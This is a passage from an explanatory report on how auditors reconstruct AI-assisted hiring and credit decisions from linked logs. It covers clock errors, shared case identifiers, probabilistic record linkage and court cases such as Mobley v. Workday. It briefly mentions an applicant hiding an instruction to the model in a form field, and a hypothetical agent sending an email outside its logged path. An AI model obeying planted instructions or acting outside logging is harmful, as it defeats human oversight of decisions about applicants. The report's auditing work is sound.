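The query returns five entries. The last column below shows the order that the auditor gets by following the links instead of the times.

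| Entry | Time in the entry | Refers to | Order by links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer 204: CV sent to the ranking tool | 09:12:10 | None | 1 |
| Run 8841: score 58, version 4.2 | 09:14:03 | Transfer 204 | 2 |
| Applicant tracking system: status "rejected" | 09:19:30 | Review 5526, event 2 | 5 |
| Review 5526, event 1: opened | 09:20:10 | Run 8841 | 3 |
| Review 5526, event 2: rejected | 09:20:16 | Review 5526, event 1 | 4 |

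The review began before the rejection, although sorting the records by time puts the rejection first. The applicant tracking system's entry refers to event 2 of review 5526, so it must have been written after that event. The numbers within the review also put the opening before the rejection.

The links can also narrow the estimate of the clock error. Let *d* be the number of seconds by which the applicant tracking system's clock runs behind the other two clocks, and assume that those two agree and that *d* stays constant. The earlier comparison of the recruiter's rejection with the system's entry showed that *d* is at least 46. The ranking tool cannot have scored a CV before the system sent it, so the corrected time of the transfer entry, 09:12:10 + *d*, can be no later than the scoring time, 09:14:03. This means *d* is at most 113. The true error, 90 seconds, lies between these limits.

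The auditor can now write a timeline:

| Step | What happened | Time by the ranking and review clocks | Evidence for the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The applicant tracking system sent the CV | 09:12:56 to 09:14:03 | Derived |
| 2 | Version 4.2 of the tool gave a score of 58 | 09:14:03 | Observed |
| 3 | Recruiter 12 opened the application | 09:20:10 | Observed |
| 4 | Recruiter 12 rejected it | 09:20:16 | Observed |
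| 5 | The applicant tracking system recorded the rejection | 09:20:16 to 09:21:23 | Derived |

The labels in the last column come from *Evidence-Calibrated Runtime Reconstruction for Agent Skills Across Heterogeneous Coding Agents* (2026), which describes a method for reconstructing the work of coding agents. Observed evidence appears directly in a record, derived evidence follows from records by a fixed rule, and inferred evidence is an uncertain guess. The method never upgrades a guess to a stronger label without disclosing the change. It also stores the time an event occurred separately from the time the log received it. An applicant tracking system that did this would keep both the recruiter's 09:20:16 and its own 09:19:30, and anyone comparing the two would notice the clock error.

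### Gaps, versions and unknowns

In the fourth step, the auditor looks for links to missing entries and for gaps in the numbering. To find an action the software never logged, the auditor needs a record from another system. In an invented example from Zhao, an AI agent's log has a valid digital signature and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four such emails from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. An auditor of hiring decisions could similarly compare the rejections in the applicant tracking system with the emails the mail server sent.

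In the fifth step, the auditor needs the versions that applied when the tool scored A-17, not today's. Suppose the tool recommended rejecting everyone below 60 that morning, and the employer lowered the cut-off to 55 a week later. An auditor who used the new cut-off would wrongly conclude that the tool had recommended an interview and the recruiter had overruled it. Looking up the cut-off by date is risky if it changed on the day of the decision and the clocks disagree. It is safer to store the versions of both the rules and the model in each inference record.

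Zhao's three verdicts are useful for the last step: the records support a claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable. In another of the invented examples, an agent sends an email without recording a correlation identifier or any approval, and the server that stores approvals has lost its log for that hour. The verdict is undecidable, because the absence of an approval "is in the record and may not be in the world". Likewise, if the employer had lost its review log, the auditor of A-17 should report that nobody can tell whether a recruiter opened the application, not that no recruiter did. The auditor should also report the lost log as a separate finding.

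Even with all five entries, the auditor doesn't know whether Recruiter 12 had read a printed copy of the CV the day before, or would have rejected A-17 without seeing the score.

### Ordering events without trusting the clocks

Leslie Lamport's 1978 paper *Time, clocks, and the ordering of events in a distributed system* shows that "happened before" gives only a partial order of events across separate systems, so some pairs of events have no order. One event happened before another if both took place in that sequence within one system, if the first was the sending of a message and the second its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

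Lamport's logical clocks put this into practice with counters instead of times. Each system raises its counter at every event and sends the value with the work. A system that receives a higher value moves its own counter past it. If every counter started at zero, sending the CV would get the value 1. The ranking tool would receive the CV at 2 and score it at 3, and every later event would get a higher number, even if some systems' clocks ran slow.

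If a second recruiter opened A-17 on another screen while the first was rejecting it, and the two screens exchanged no messages, no counter or link could show who acted first, and the auditor would have to rely on the clocks.

An outside timestamp does not establish the order of events either. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes registering fingerprints of an agent's records on a blockchain so that auditors can detect later changes. The registration time proves that a record existed by then, but network delays or batching can make records arrive in the wrong order. Brömme therefore recommends that a separate controller number the events and link each one to the event before it.

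### What accurate clocks can do

Accurate clocks let an auditor order events that have no links, and measure how long work took between systems. According to Sharma, Shah and colleagues (2026) in *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems*, timestamps give the right order as long as ε, the largest difference between any two of the clocks, is less than Δt, the shortest gap between two related events. In the hiring case, ε was 90 seconds and the rejection took 44 seconds to reach the applicant tracking system, so the timestamps put the two events in the wrong order.

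They tested this on a language model pipeline whose stages ran on separate computers. They shifted the timestamps of the stage that ran the model by up to 50 milliseconds and counted contradictions, such as a message that seemed to arrive before it was sent. They found none at shifts of up to 3 milliseconds and clear ones at 5, though these thresholds would differ on systems other than this small cluster. The pipeline's speed and answers hardly changed, so its operators would have had no other sign of trouble. In early trials, automatic synchronisation had left some clocks more than 600 milliseconds out.

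Better synchronisation makes ε smaller but never zero. An error too small to reverse the order of events can still distort the delay between them. If the applicant tracking system's clock had been only 30 seconds slow, it would have recorded the rejection at 09:20:30. The order would have looked right, and the auditor would have calculated a delay of 14 seconds instead of 44 with no reason to doubt it. An ordinary timestamp does not show how accurate it is, as *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out.

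US securities regulation combines strict clock rules with links and sequence numbers. Exchanges and brokers report orders to a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. FINRA, the brokers' regulator, requires their clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of the national atomic clock for automated events and within one second for manual ones (*6820. Clock Synchronization*, 2017). Brokers must keep a log for five years of each synchronisation and each time a clock drifts too far. Exchanges must stay within 100 microseconds for automated events, according to the CAT NMS Plan's *Standards for Self Reporting Deviations of Clock Synchronization Standards to FINRA CAT* (2020).

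Even with these tolerances, timestamps cannot put every event in order. Two brokers' clocks could each be 50 milliseconds off in opposite directions, and so differ by 100. The CAT NMS Plan (2020), under which the exchanges run the database, accepts that orders cannot be sequenced by timestamp alone because clocks drift, so it also relies on links between parent and child events. Even the links could fail if a broker changed one order twice with the same timestamp. The database would not show whether the broker had cut the order to 300 shares and then raised it to 400, or the reverse. The Plan considered asking brokers for a sequence number in such cases, and the current specification, the CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026), has a section on sequence numbers.

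Hiring needs far less precision, because people take seconds or minutes over each step. If each of the employer's clocks had been within one second of the correct time, the timestamps would have put the events of A-17 in the right order. With a synchronisation log like the brokers', the employer could also have identified which clock was wrong. The links alone are not enough to identify it.

### Identity checks for a credit product

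Guda and colleagues give the fullest account of this kind of reconstruction in a working business, in this case a lender. Before AI agents took over most of the lender's identity checks, automated rules and human reviewers together handled about 100 cases a day, and a typical case took two to three days. With the agents, about four in five cases finished the same day, and human reviewers dealt with the rest within a week.

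One agent coordinated others that verified identity documents, fetched credit bureau data, checked which payment policy applied and decided whether the applicant needed further verification. The software logged each tool call. Engineers could use these logs for debugging, but the entries did not contain the case identifier from the lender's main system, so an auditor could not reliably find the documents and policy checks behind a particular refusal. This was also a legal problem, because US lenders must give accurate reasons for refusing credit.

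The team then required every tool call to carry the case identifier in a header, and the software logged it again with every response. This let internal auditors start from any case identifier and rebuild the full chain of tool calls, either forwards from the opening of the case or backwards from the refusal.

The change took a lot of work because the existing tools had no place for a case identifier. The team had to alter every tool's interface, then retest and revalidate each tool. Guda and colleagues conclude that developers need to include the identifier when they design a tool, because logging infrastructure cannot supply it later. They do not say how much time or money the change required.

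The evidence comes from one deployment, and the paper does not report how many cases auditors tried to reconstruct or what share they could reconstruct before and after the change. Outsiders cannot check the result because the lender's records are confidential. Still, the tool-call logs existed before the change, so the added identifier is the most likely reason for the improvement.

The identifier could not fix two other problems. The first was the outdated policy, which the agents kept using until a person approved its replacement. The paper describes this approval step inconsistently, as both the cause of the delay and part of the later remedy. It proposes that the software send affected cases to a human reviewer while a new version of the policy awaits approval.

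The other problem was that about one in nine applicants could not use the automated process because it required both a working phone number and a working email address, and they had only one. They never entered the process, so a search of its case records would not reveal them. The same could happen in hiring if an online form turns people away before the applicant tracking system creates an application identifier for an auditor to search for.

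### A check with three results

Guda and colleagues also set out a reference design in which software checks every case automatically. It rests on five invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every case:

| Invariant | What must be true |
|---|---|
| C1 | Every event in the case carries the same case identifier, and the event numbers have no gaps |
| C2 | Agents use only the tools allowed for their role and task |
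| C3 | Every policy used was approved and in force at the time |
| C4 | The model receives only selected fields, without personal data |
| C5 | The case identifier is enough to recover the tools, policy, redaction and factors behind the decision |

The reconstruction algorithm fetches all the events with one case identifier and returns one of three results:

- **FAILED** means that there are no events, an event is malformed, the numbering has a gap, or the model received data without proof of redaction.
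- **INCOMPLETE** means that the policy, the decision or every tool call is missing, that the links do not connect, or that another check on the invariants did not pass.
- **COMPLETE** means that the case passed every check.

The design lets the decision take effect only if the result is COMPLETE. Any other case goes to a human reviewer.

The paper then proves that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm returns COMPLETE for a case if and only if all five invariants hold for it. The proof works through the algorithm line by line and shows that the checks return another result exactly when an invariant fails. The theorem is therefore close to a restatement of how the authors built the algorithm, and its practical value depends on the assumptions. The authors published code that tests the theorem on randomly generated synthetic cases, but this code is not the lender's production system.

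### When the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that no tool call or model call bypasses the logging. If a developer's script calls the credit bureau directly, the log has no record of the call and shows no gap, so the algorithm can return COMPLETE for a case that broke the rules. Guda and colleagues regard such bypasses as the main way the guarantee fails in practice.

It also assumes that the software never files an event under the wrong case. The numbering would not reveal such a mistake, because each event gets its number when the software adds it to a case. Suppose A-17 has events 1 to 5 and the software files its next event under A-18 by mistake. That event gets the next number in A-18, and the next event correctly filed under A-17 gets number 6. Neither case has a gap in its numbering, but A-17 is missing an event and A-18 contains one about someone else.

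Numbering also cannot reveal that the last event in a case is missing, because no number follows it. The algorithm would detect a missing decision, since it requires one, but it might not detect the loss of a later event, such as a recruiter's reversal of the rejection.

Three more assumptions are that the log records every field the checks need, that nobody alters the log, and that the services supplying permissions and policy versions are correct. The last assumption matters because the outdated policy still counted as approved, so the check could have returned COMPLETE for every affected applicant. Even when all the assumptions hold, COMPLETE means only that an auditor can reconstruct the decision, which may still be wrong.

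Zhao explains why a better algorithm could not remove the first weakness. An unlogged violation would leave an organisation with the same records as no violation, so no sound rule based only on those records can confirm that every action complied. The lender would need a record written by someone else, such as the credit bureau's list of requests.

A reconstructed case can help detect some manipulation, such as an instruction to the model that an applicant has hidden in a form field. Guda and colleagues suggest comparing the factors behind the decision with those the policy calls for. This comparison would flag an instruction that pushed the decision away from the policy, but not one that produced a result the policy also allowed.

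### The cost of finding one case

Guda and colleagues also argue that a mandatory case identifier keeps audits practical as the log grows. They give the time to reconstruct case *c* as *O*(*E*<sub>case</sub>), so it grows in proportion to the number of events in that case, not the number in the whole log.

Suppose a lender handles 100 cases a day and logs 20 events for each. The log holds 730,000 events after one year and 7.3 million after ten. A case identifier lets the database fetch the 20 events for one case, which an auditor might otherwise have to find by searching the whole log.

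This is true only if the database keeps an index of case identifiers. Finding an entry in a typical index takes only slightly longer as the log grows, with about 20 comparisons after one year and 23 after ten. The paper derives the claim from theory and reports no measured times. It also assumes a single log. For a hiring decision, waiting for a vendor to export its records may take far longer than any search.

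### Reconstructing, rerunning and explaining

Reconstruction differs from running the model again and from explaining its output:

| Exercise | Question about A-17 | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Which score did the recruiter see, and what happened next? | Linked records |
| Rerun | Would the tool give the same score again? | The same CV, settings and model version |
| Explanation | Why was the score 58? | Tests of the model itself |

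*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which software rebuilds the state of a case from its starting point and the ordered log alone, without calling the model. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so calling it again may not reproduce the original output. If the ranking tool now gave A-17 a score of 61, above the cut-off of 60, the employer should know, because the change would suggest that the tool is unreliable near the cut-off. But the recruiter would still have seen 58 that morning. The vendor may also have retired the old version, making an exact rerun impossible.

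Another option is to replay recorded outputs. *MAS-Lab* (Augé, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment for groups of AI agents that records every model request and tool call in order and can replay the recording. An engineer could use such a replay to check whether the review screen displayed a score of 58 correctly, without running the model again.

Explaining the score takes different work, such as changing one item in the CV and scoring it again. A reason the model gave at the time is not enough, because the record proves only that the model wrote it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* handles this by labelling entries by source. It treats items that software extracted from documents as facts and an agent's recommendation as an assertion. These labels do not establish whether a statement is true.

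### The Brain API comparison

In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) tries to measure how much an auditor can learn from a record alone. Chernov proposes software that chooses which service should carry out a request and saves a record of the choice, called a decision artifact. Chernov compares this artifact with an admission log, which records whether a checker accepted or rejected one proposed change to a computer system. The test cases come from a public library of rules for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers.

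Chernov asked six questions of each record:

| Question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which service handled it? | Yes | No |
| What else did the system consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a permitted alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor derive the decision again from the record? | Yes | No |

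On average, the decision artifact answered 6.0 of the six questions and the admission log 2.0.

The gap is largely explained by the fact that Chernov both designed the artifact and chose the questions. An admission checker receives one proposal at a time, so its log cannot describe alternatives it never received. The artifact would have scored lower on other questions. Chernov lists seven things it should contain, but the example in the paper has only three of them in full. It identifies the original request without storing its details, and it omits the circumstances at the time of the decision. An auditor could not learn either from this record, even though it scored six out of six.

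The last question has the most objective test. Using only the artifacts, Chernov selected the highest-ranked option that had passed the rules, and this matched the system's decision in all ten cases. This confirms that the final choice followed from the recorded scores and rule checks, but not that the scores and checks were correct. Chernov also acknowledges that ten cases is a small sample.

Employers could use the same idea on a small scale. If the inference record for A-17 contains the score of 58 and the cut-off of 60, an auditor can confirm that the tool's rule led to a recommendation to reject. Without the cut-off, the auditor could not check whether the recommendation followed from the rule.

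## What happens when the identifier is missing

A log entry without a shared identifier looks normal on its own. The auditor usually notices the problem only when trying to join the entry to others, and it can take five forms:

| What the auditor finds | Example | Wrong conclusion the auditor might draw |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome with no model output | The employer rejected A-17, but no score has that number | AI played no part in the rejection |
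| An output with no review | A-17 has a score of 58 but no oversight event | Software rejected A-17 without human review |
| A review tied to the wrong output | The recruiter saw a score of 58, but the records point to a later score of 66 | The recruiter overruled the tool |
| One person's records attached to another | The score filed under A-17 belongs to A-71 | A-17 scored 31 |
| No trace of an event | The applicant remembers asking for a human review, but no log contains the request | The applicant never asked |

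### An outcome with no model output

If the ranking tool drops the application identifier, the applicant tracking system still shows a rejection, but the score in the provider's log can no longer be linked to it. The employer can't tell from its own records whether the tool scored A-17 or never did, as might happen if the application arrived after the recruiter had drawn up the shortlist.

The applicant may never learn that a score existed. If the tool overlooked a forklift licence on the CV, the applicant has no reason to ask for a correction.

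In Colorado, an employer must send a disclosure to rejected applicants if a covered tool contributed to the decision. Without a shared identifier, the employer may not be able to tell which rejections those were. It can then send the disclosure to every rejected applicant, which would misinform some of them, or risk leaving out people who are entitled to it. If the provider announces that version 4.2 of the tool misread licences for a week, the employer also has to recheck every rejection from that week, because it can't tell which ones involved that version.

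Some tools record why a score is missing. Workday, a large supplier of HR software, sells a feature called Candidate Skills Match that compares an applicant's skills with a job posting. Its possible results include "pending" and "unable to score", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). An auditor can learn more from either result than from an empty field.

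### An output with no review

A score without an oversight event may mean that nobody reviewed the application, or that the recruiter has not got to it yet. It may also mean that a recruiter reviewed it, but the review software filed the event under its own number.

Hou and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with coding agents. An abandoned session looks the same as one whose code has not appeared yet, so they suggest using a time limit or having the agent signal that it has stopped. An employer could set the time limit at the point when the vacancy closes, then list every scored application that still has no review.

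A rejected applicant may reasonably suspect that the decision was fully automated and spend months disputing a review that did take place. Without the identifier, the employer can't prove that the review happened, even if its recruiters read every CV. In Colorado, it may also be unable to rebut the presumption that the score mattered.

### A review tied to the wrong output

Suppose the tool scores A-17 at 58 and the recruiter rejects the application. The applicant then sends a corrected CV, which the tool scores at 66. If the review event contains the application identifier but no output identifier, a report that uses the latest score will match the rejection with 66. Because the cut-off is 60, the recruiter will appear to have overruled a recommendation to interview, when they actually followed a recommendation to reject.

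The applicant would then receive a misleading explanation and might not learn that nobody had considered the corrected CV. Colorado's rules count a decision that departs from the output as evidence that the output did not matter, so the employer could make a false statement in good faith.

The same CV can also receive different scores. For *Humanless Resources?*, Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. In one test, it created ten identical job listings and ten candidates with the same CV, and had each candidate apply to one listing. Both platforms scored the identical applications inconsistently, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. An auditor therefore can't substitute one score for another just because both came from the same CV.

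### One person's records attached to another

When the identifier is missing, typing errors and shared names can attach a score to the wrong person. Sorting one column of a spreadsheet without the others would do this to nearly every score.

If applicant A-17 receives the explanation for A-71's score of 31, the explanation may describe gaps in a stranger's work history. A-17 can't correct any errors in it because the facts are about someone else, and A-71 has lost some privacy. If the mix-up happened before the recruiter decided, the employer may have rejected the wrong person. In the EU, sending one applicant's data to another can be a personal data breach that the employer has to report.

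This failure is hard to find because there are still 40 scores and 40 reviews, so nothing appears to be missing. Wong and Chen warn that a false attribution can do more damage than an acknowledged gap, since one AI agent can be blamed for what another did. One safeguard is to store a second fact, such as the vacancy number, in both records and compare it after the join. Comparing vacancy numbers would expose a mix-up between vacancies, but not one between two applicants for the same job.

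### No trace of an event

In the last row of the table, the applicant remembers emailing a request for human review, but the employer has no record of it. The request may have gone to an unmonitored inbox, or the applicant may never have sent it. The applicant could lose the chance of a human review, and the employer can't show that it didn't ignore a request.

When there is no record to join, the auditor needs evidence from outside the employer's logs, such as the applicant's sent mail. An employer can create such evidence by automatically sending a receipt with a request number, which the applicant can use to prove that the request arrived. If the employer can show that its system reliably sends receipts, a missing receipt also suggests that no request arrived.

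### Matching records by probability

When records have no shared identifier, an auditor can try to match them by comparing other information they have in common. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) sets out the mathematics of this method, called probabilistic record linkage. Statisticians and medical researchers use it to combine files about the same people.

Suppose that the employer's record for A-17 shows a score of 58 from version 4.2, received at 09:14. The provider's log has 2,000 runs without application numbers, and exactly one of them scored A-17. For each field that the two logs share, the auditor needs two probabilities:

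- ***m*** is the chance that the field agrees if the two records belong together. It is usually below 1, because clocks drift and people make typing errors.
- ***u*** is the chance that it agrees if they do not. For example, if half of all runs used version 4.2, *u* is 0.5 for the version.

A field that agrees multiplies the odds of a match by *m*/*u*, and a field that disagrees multiplies them by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*). The product for all the fields is the likelihood ratio, *R*. It shows how many times more likely this pattern of agreement is for a true pair than for a false one. If three fields agree:

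*R* = (*m*<sub>1</sub>/*u*<sub>1</sub>) × (*m*<sub>2</sub>/*u*<sub>2</sub>) × (*m*<sub>3</sub>/*u*<sub>3</sub>)

| Field | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 |
| Model version | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.98 |
| Score | 0.98 | 0.03 | 32.67 |

The likelihood ratio is 47.5 × 1.98 × 32.67, or about 3,070. Only one of the 2,000 runs is the right one, so the odds for any given run were 1 to 1,999 before the comparison. Afterwards they are 3,070 to 1,999, or about 1.54 to 1, so even with such a large ratio, the probability that this is the right run is only about 61%.

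Counting the expected matches gives the same answer. A wrong run agrees on all three fields with probability 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.0003, so about 0.6 of the 1,999 wrong runs will agree by chance. The right run agrees with probability of about 0.92, so a run that agrees on all three fields has a 0.92/(0.92 + 0.6), or about 61%, chance of being the right one.

One disagreement can change the result completely. If the time and score agree but the version does not, the probability falls to about 1.5%.

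Fellegi and Sunter's method links pairs of records above an upper threshold, rejects pairs below a lower one and leaves the rest for a person to check. The right thresholds depend on the purpose. A researcher estimating average scores may tolerate some wrong links, but an employer explaining a rejection to one applicant should not rely on a 61% chance of having the right score.

The 61% is for one run considered alone. If the auditor compares all 2,000 runs and only one agrees on all three fields, the probability that it is the right run rises to about 95%. If two agree, each has a probability of just under 50%. Both figures assume that the right run is in the log. If there is a 10% chance that the provider lost it, the 95% falls to about 89%.

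### Why batch scoring misleads the calculation

Multiplying the ratios assumes that agreement on one field does not change the chance of agreement on another, either among true pairs or among false pairs. Batch scoring breaks this independence assumption because the runs in a batch have much in common.

Suppose the provider's 2,000 runs came from 50 batches of 40 applicants. A wrong run that agrees on the time is probably from the same batch as the right one, so it almost certainly used the same version. The version then adds no information once the time agrees. Removing its ratio of 1.98 roughly halves *R* and reduces the probability from 61% to about 44%.

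The scores in a batch may also be similar, for instance when a vacancy attracts people with similar qualifications. If a wrong run from the same batch has a 10% chance of having the same score, rather than 3%, about four wrong runs will agree on everything. The probability that a matching run is the right one then falls to about 19%, but an auditor who assumed independence would still report 61%.

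The auditor also has to estimate *m* and *u*, for example by checking a sample of pairs known from other evidence to match or not match. Without such a sample, the auditor can't tell how often the method makes wrong links.

### Two logs of the same coding agents

Hou and colleagues encountered these problems when they tried to combine coding agents' transcripts with the gateway's log. Their software ran for 93 days and covered four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, across 23 projects. The transcripts contained 51 sessions and 6,775 requests, but the gateway had recorded only 91 of those requests, or 1.3%.

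The gap arose from how the developers logged in. Requests made with an access key went through the gateway, while requests made through a subscription bypassed it. A shared identifier would not have filled the gap, because the gateway had no entries for the subscription requests. The same could happen in hiring if a recruiter pasted CVs into a personal chatbot account.

For the requests that did appear in both places, the software matched records if they had similar times, the same model name and the same token counts. However, a separate trace of 60 requests showed that the model name can be unreliable. The gateway listed MiniMax-M2.7 for all 60, because its routing policy had chosen that model. The transcript listed claude-sonnet-4-6, the model that the agent had requested. Both entries were accurate, but a rule requiring the names to match would have rejected all 60 correct pairs. In Fellegi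 and Sunter's terms, *m* for the model name would have been 0. Comparing the requested model in each log would avoid this problem.

Hou and colleagues did not measure their matching rule's error rate. They say that anyone relying on the combined records would first need to know how often the rule makes false matches, misses true ones or finds several candidates. Because the study covered one small deployment, they present it as evidence that these gaps exist rather than an estimate of how common they are. The 98.7% figure depends mainly on how this group logged in, so it would be wrong to apply it to other organisations.

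### Marking links as observed or inferred

If an auditor links records by inference, later readers need to be able to tell those links from exact ones. Wong and Chen built this distinction into ExecWeave.

When an AI agent's log contains a command, ExecWeave searches for a running program that fits it, by default within three seconds. If it finds exactly one, it adds a link labelled `inferred=true` and `causal=false`. If two records contain the same request identifier, it can mark the link as an exact match with `inferred=false`. It still sets `causal=false`, because a shared identifier shows that the records concern the same request, not that one caused the other.

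ExecWeave also grades the evidence for each finding. Grade A is for effects that the operating system's records tie to a particular program, D is for inferred links, and U is for missing or unclassified evidence. A finding gets the grade of its weakest link. By this rule, an auditor who guessed which score a recruiter reviewed could not present the whole reconstruction as exact, even if an identifier connected the review to the rejection.

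Each inferred link also has a score between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the type of evidence. The score is not a probability, and ExecWeave does not use it to choose between candidates.

In Wong and Chen's tests on invented event logs, a rule that always chose the nearest of several matching programs made false links that ExecWeave avoided. ExecWeave can still make a false link when a record is missing, because a wrong program may be the only match left. A simpler rule that compared only the program file's location did equally well, so the tests provide no evidence that ExecWeave's more complex matching is more accurate.

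Wong and Chen also measured how often the right program would be missing. ExecWeave's portable version checks at intervals which programs are running, so it can miss a program that starts and finishes between checks. They ran each combination 30 times:

| How long the program ran (median) | Time between checks | Runs in which ExecWeave detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds | 18 of 30 |
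| 16 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds | 0 of 30 |
| 61 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds | 21 of 30 |
| 263 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds | 13 of 30 |
| 513 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds | 30 of 30 |

A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that a short program did not run, but much stronger evidence that a program lasting longer than the interval did not run. Auditors of hiring decisions could similarly ask how often any log misses the kind of event they are looking for.

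In a trial with real software, three agents made four requests to a language model on the same computer. ExecWeave correctly connected all three agents to the running program, but one trial is too few to estimate an error rate.

An employer that has to repair old records could adopt the same labels. It should store each inferred link separately from the original identifiers, along with the fields compared, the estimated probability and the number of other possible matches. If it wrote 8841 directly into an old review event, a later auditor would mistake the inferred identifier for an original one.

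### Mobley v. Workday

No court or public auditor appears to have reported that a question about hiring went unanswered because records lacked a shared identifier. The closest example may be *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit in which thousands of people have to establish whether AI assessed their applications.

Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's AI recommendations discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. In May 2025, the federal court in California provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. The court's order covers people who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onwards and meet three conditions:

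- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received the result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

Each condition has to be checked for each person's application, and Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period.

*Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) set up a court process for finding members of the group. Applicants first list the employers to which they applied. An outside administrator then compares those employers with Workday's list of employers that used its AI features. The lawyers later ask the employers how the AI assessed each person who joined.

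The applicants have to type the employers' names, so the court told Workday to give the administrator common misspellings and abbreviations. An identifier would avoid this kind of matching. The court chose typed names because letting applicants pick from a list would have revealed Workday's customers (*Notice of Tentative Ruling*, 2025). A match also shows only that the employer used the AI features, not that those features assessed the applicant.

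Getting the individual results has proved difficult. In May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some organisations subpoenaed by the applicants' lawyers referred them to Workday. The judge encouraged the parties to agree on a solution.

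In November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the hiring bias case against it. It argued there was no evidence that its AI had scored them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is due on 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

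According to these sources, the difficulty comes from contracts, confidentiality and control of the data; none lists a missing identifier as a cause. Workday confirmed in 2025 that it could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score with a customer's consent. This suggests that the necessary link exists for at least this feature, and that the dispute is about who may use it.

The case still shows how missing evidence can hurt applicants. The court requires the plaintiffs to show that Workday's AI did not recommend them, although the employers and Workday hold the records. Missing evidence can also hurt the employer. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns that if an employer fails to keep data on whether its hiring affects some groups worse than others, a plaintiff or agency may be able to infer that it does.

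### The audit of New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The New York State Comptroller examined how well the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025.

The auditors made test calls to the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three-quarters of the calls never reached the department responsible. Most were not logged as complaints about hiring tools, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Other complaint records lacked details of the problem or how the city had resolved it.

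These failures concern complaints that the city misdirected or documented poorly, and neither account mentions unlinked records of hiring decisions. But they show how hard it is to interpret a missing record. The city received very few complaints, which could mean that employers were following the law or that complaints were getting lost. The department said it had no evidence of widespread violations, but it declined to research why there were so few complaints. When the department checked 32 companies, it found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

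The absence of a published bias audit is just as ambiguous. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. A company with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may have concluded that its tool is exempt, or may not use such a tool.

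## Measuring how much of the record is linked

An employer does not have to wait for a complaint or a lawsuit to find out how often its records fail to connect. It can check regularly, using four measures:

| Measure | Calculation | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Complete chains | Decisions with a linked score, review and outcome, divided by all decisions that should have them | How many decisions an auditor could reconstruct |
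| Orphan rate | Entries in one log that lead to no application, divided by all entries in that log | Which system loses the identifier |
| False-link rate | Links that join the wrong records, divided by all links checked | How far an auditor can trust the joins |
| Reconstruction time | Time from the request to the finished timeline | Whether the employer can meet its deadlines |

The share of complete chains can be misleading on its own. An employer could raise it to 100% by attaching every orphan score to the application closest in time, but many of those links would be wrong. The employer should therefore count links inferred by probability separately from exact ones. To find false links, an auditor needs evidence other than the identifier, such as the name on the CV that the tool received.

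An average reconstruction time can also hide slow cases. Suppose that 90 of 100 reconstructions take an hour each and the other ten take 20 days each, because a vendor has to export its log. The median is one hour, but one request in ten would miss Colorado's 15-day deadline.

### Where to start counting

Suppose the applicant tracking system holds 1,000 decisions that used the ranking tool, but the tool logged only 900 of the runs. Each logged run has an application number and is linked to a review and an outcome. An auditor who samples runs from the inference log will find that every chain is complete, because the 100 unlogged runs cannot appear in the sample, however large it is. If the auditor starts from the outcomes instead, only 90% of the chains will be complete.

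The auditor should sample from both outcomes and scores, because sampling only from outcomes would miss problems such as orphan scores and applications that the tool scored but nobody decided.

The employer also has to define which decisions should have a score. If a recruiter rejected ten late applicants without using the tool, those decisions should have no score. But if the employer left every decision without a score out of the count, it would exclude the 100 failures in this example and report 100%. The applicant tracking system needs its own record of whether the employer used the tool for each application.

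### How small failures add up

A complete chain for application A-17 needs three joins: from the application to the score, from the score to the review, and from the review to the rejection. If each join succeeds 98% of the time and failures are independent, the share of complete chains is:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.941, or 94.1%

With a 2% failure rate in each system, about 59 of every 1,000 decisions would have a broken chain. For 99% of chains to be complete, each join would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

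Failures at different joins are often not independent. If each of three joins fails for 2% of applications, the share of complete chains can range from 94%, when no application fails more than once, to 98%, when the same applications fail at every join. An employer that knows only the failure rate for each join can't tell where its own share lies in this range, so it should also test whole chains.

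### What a sample of 59 can show

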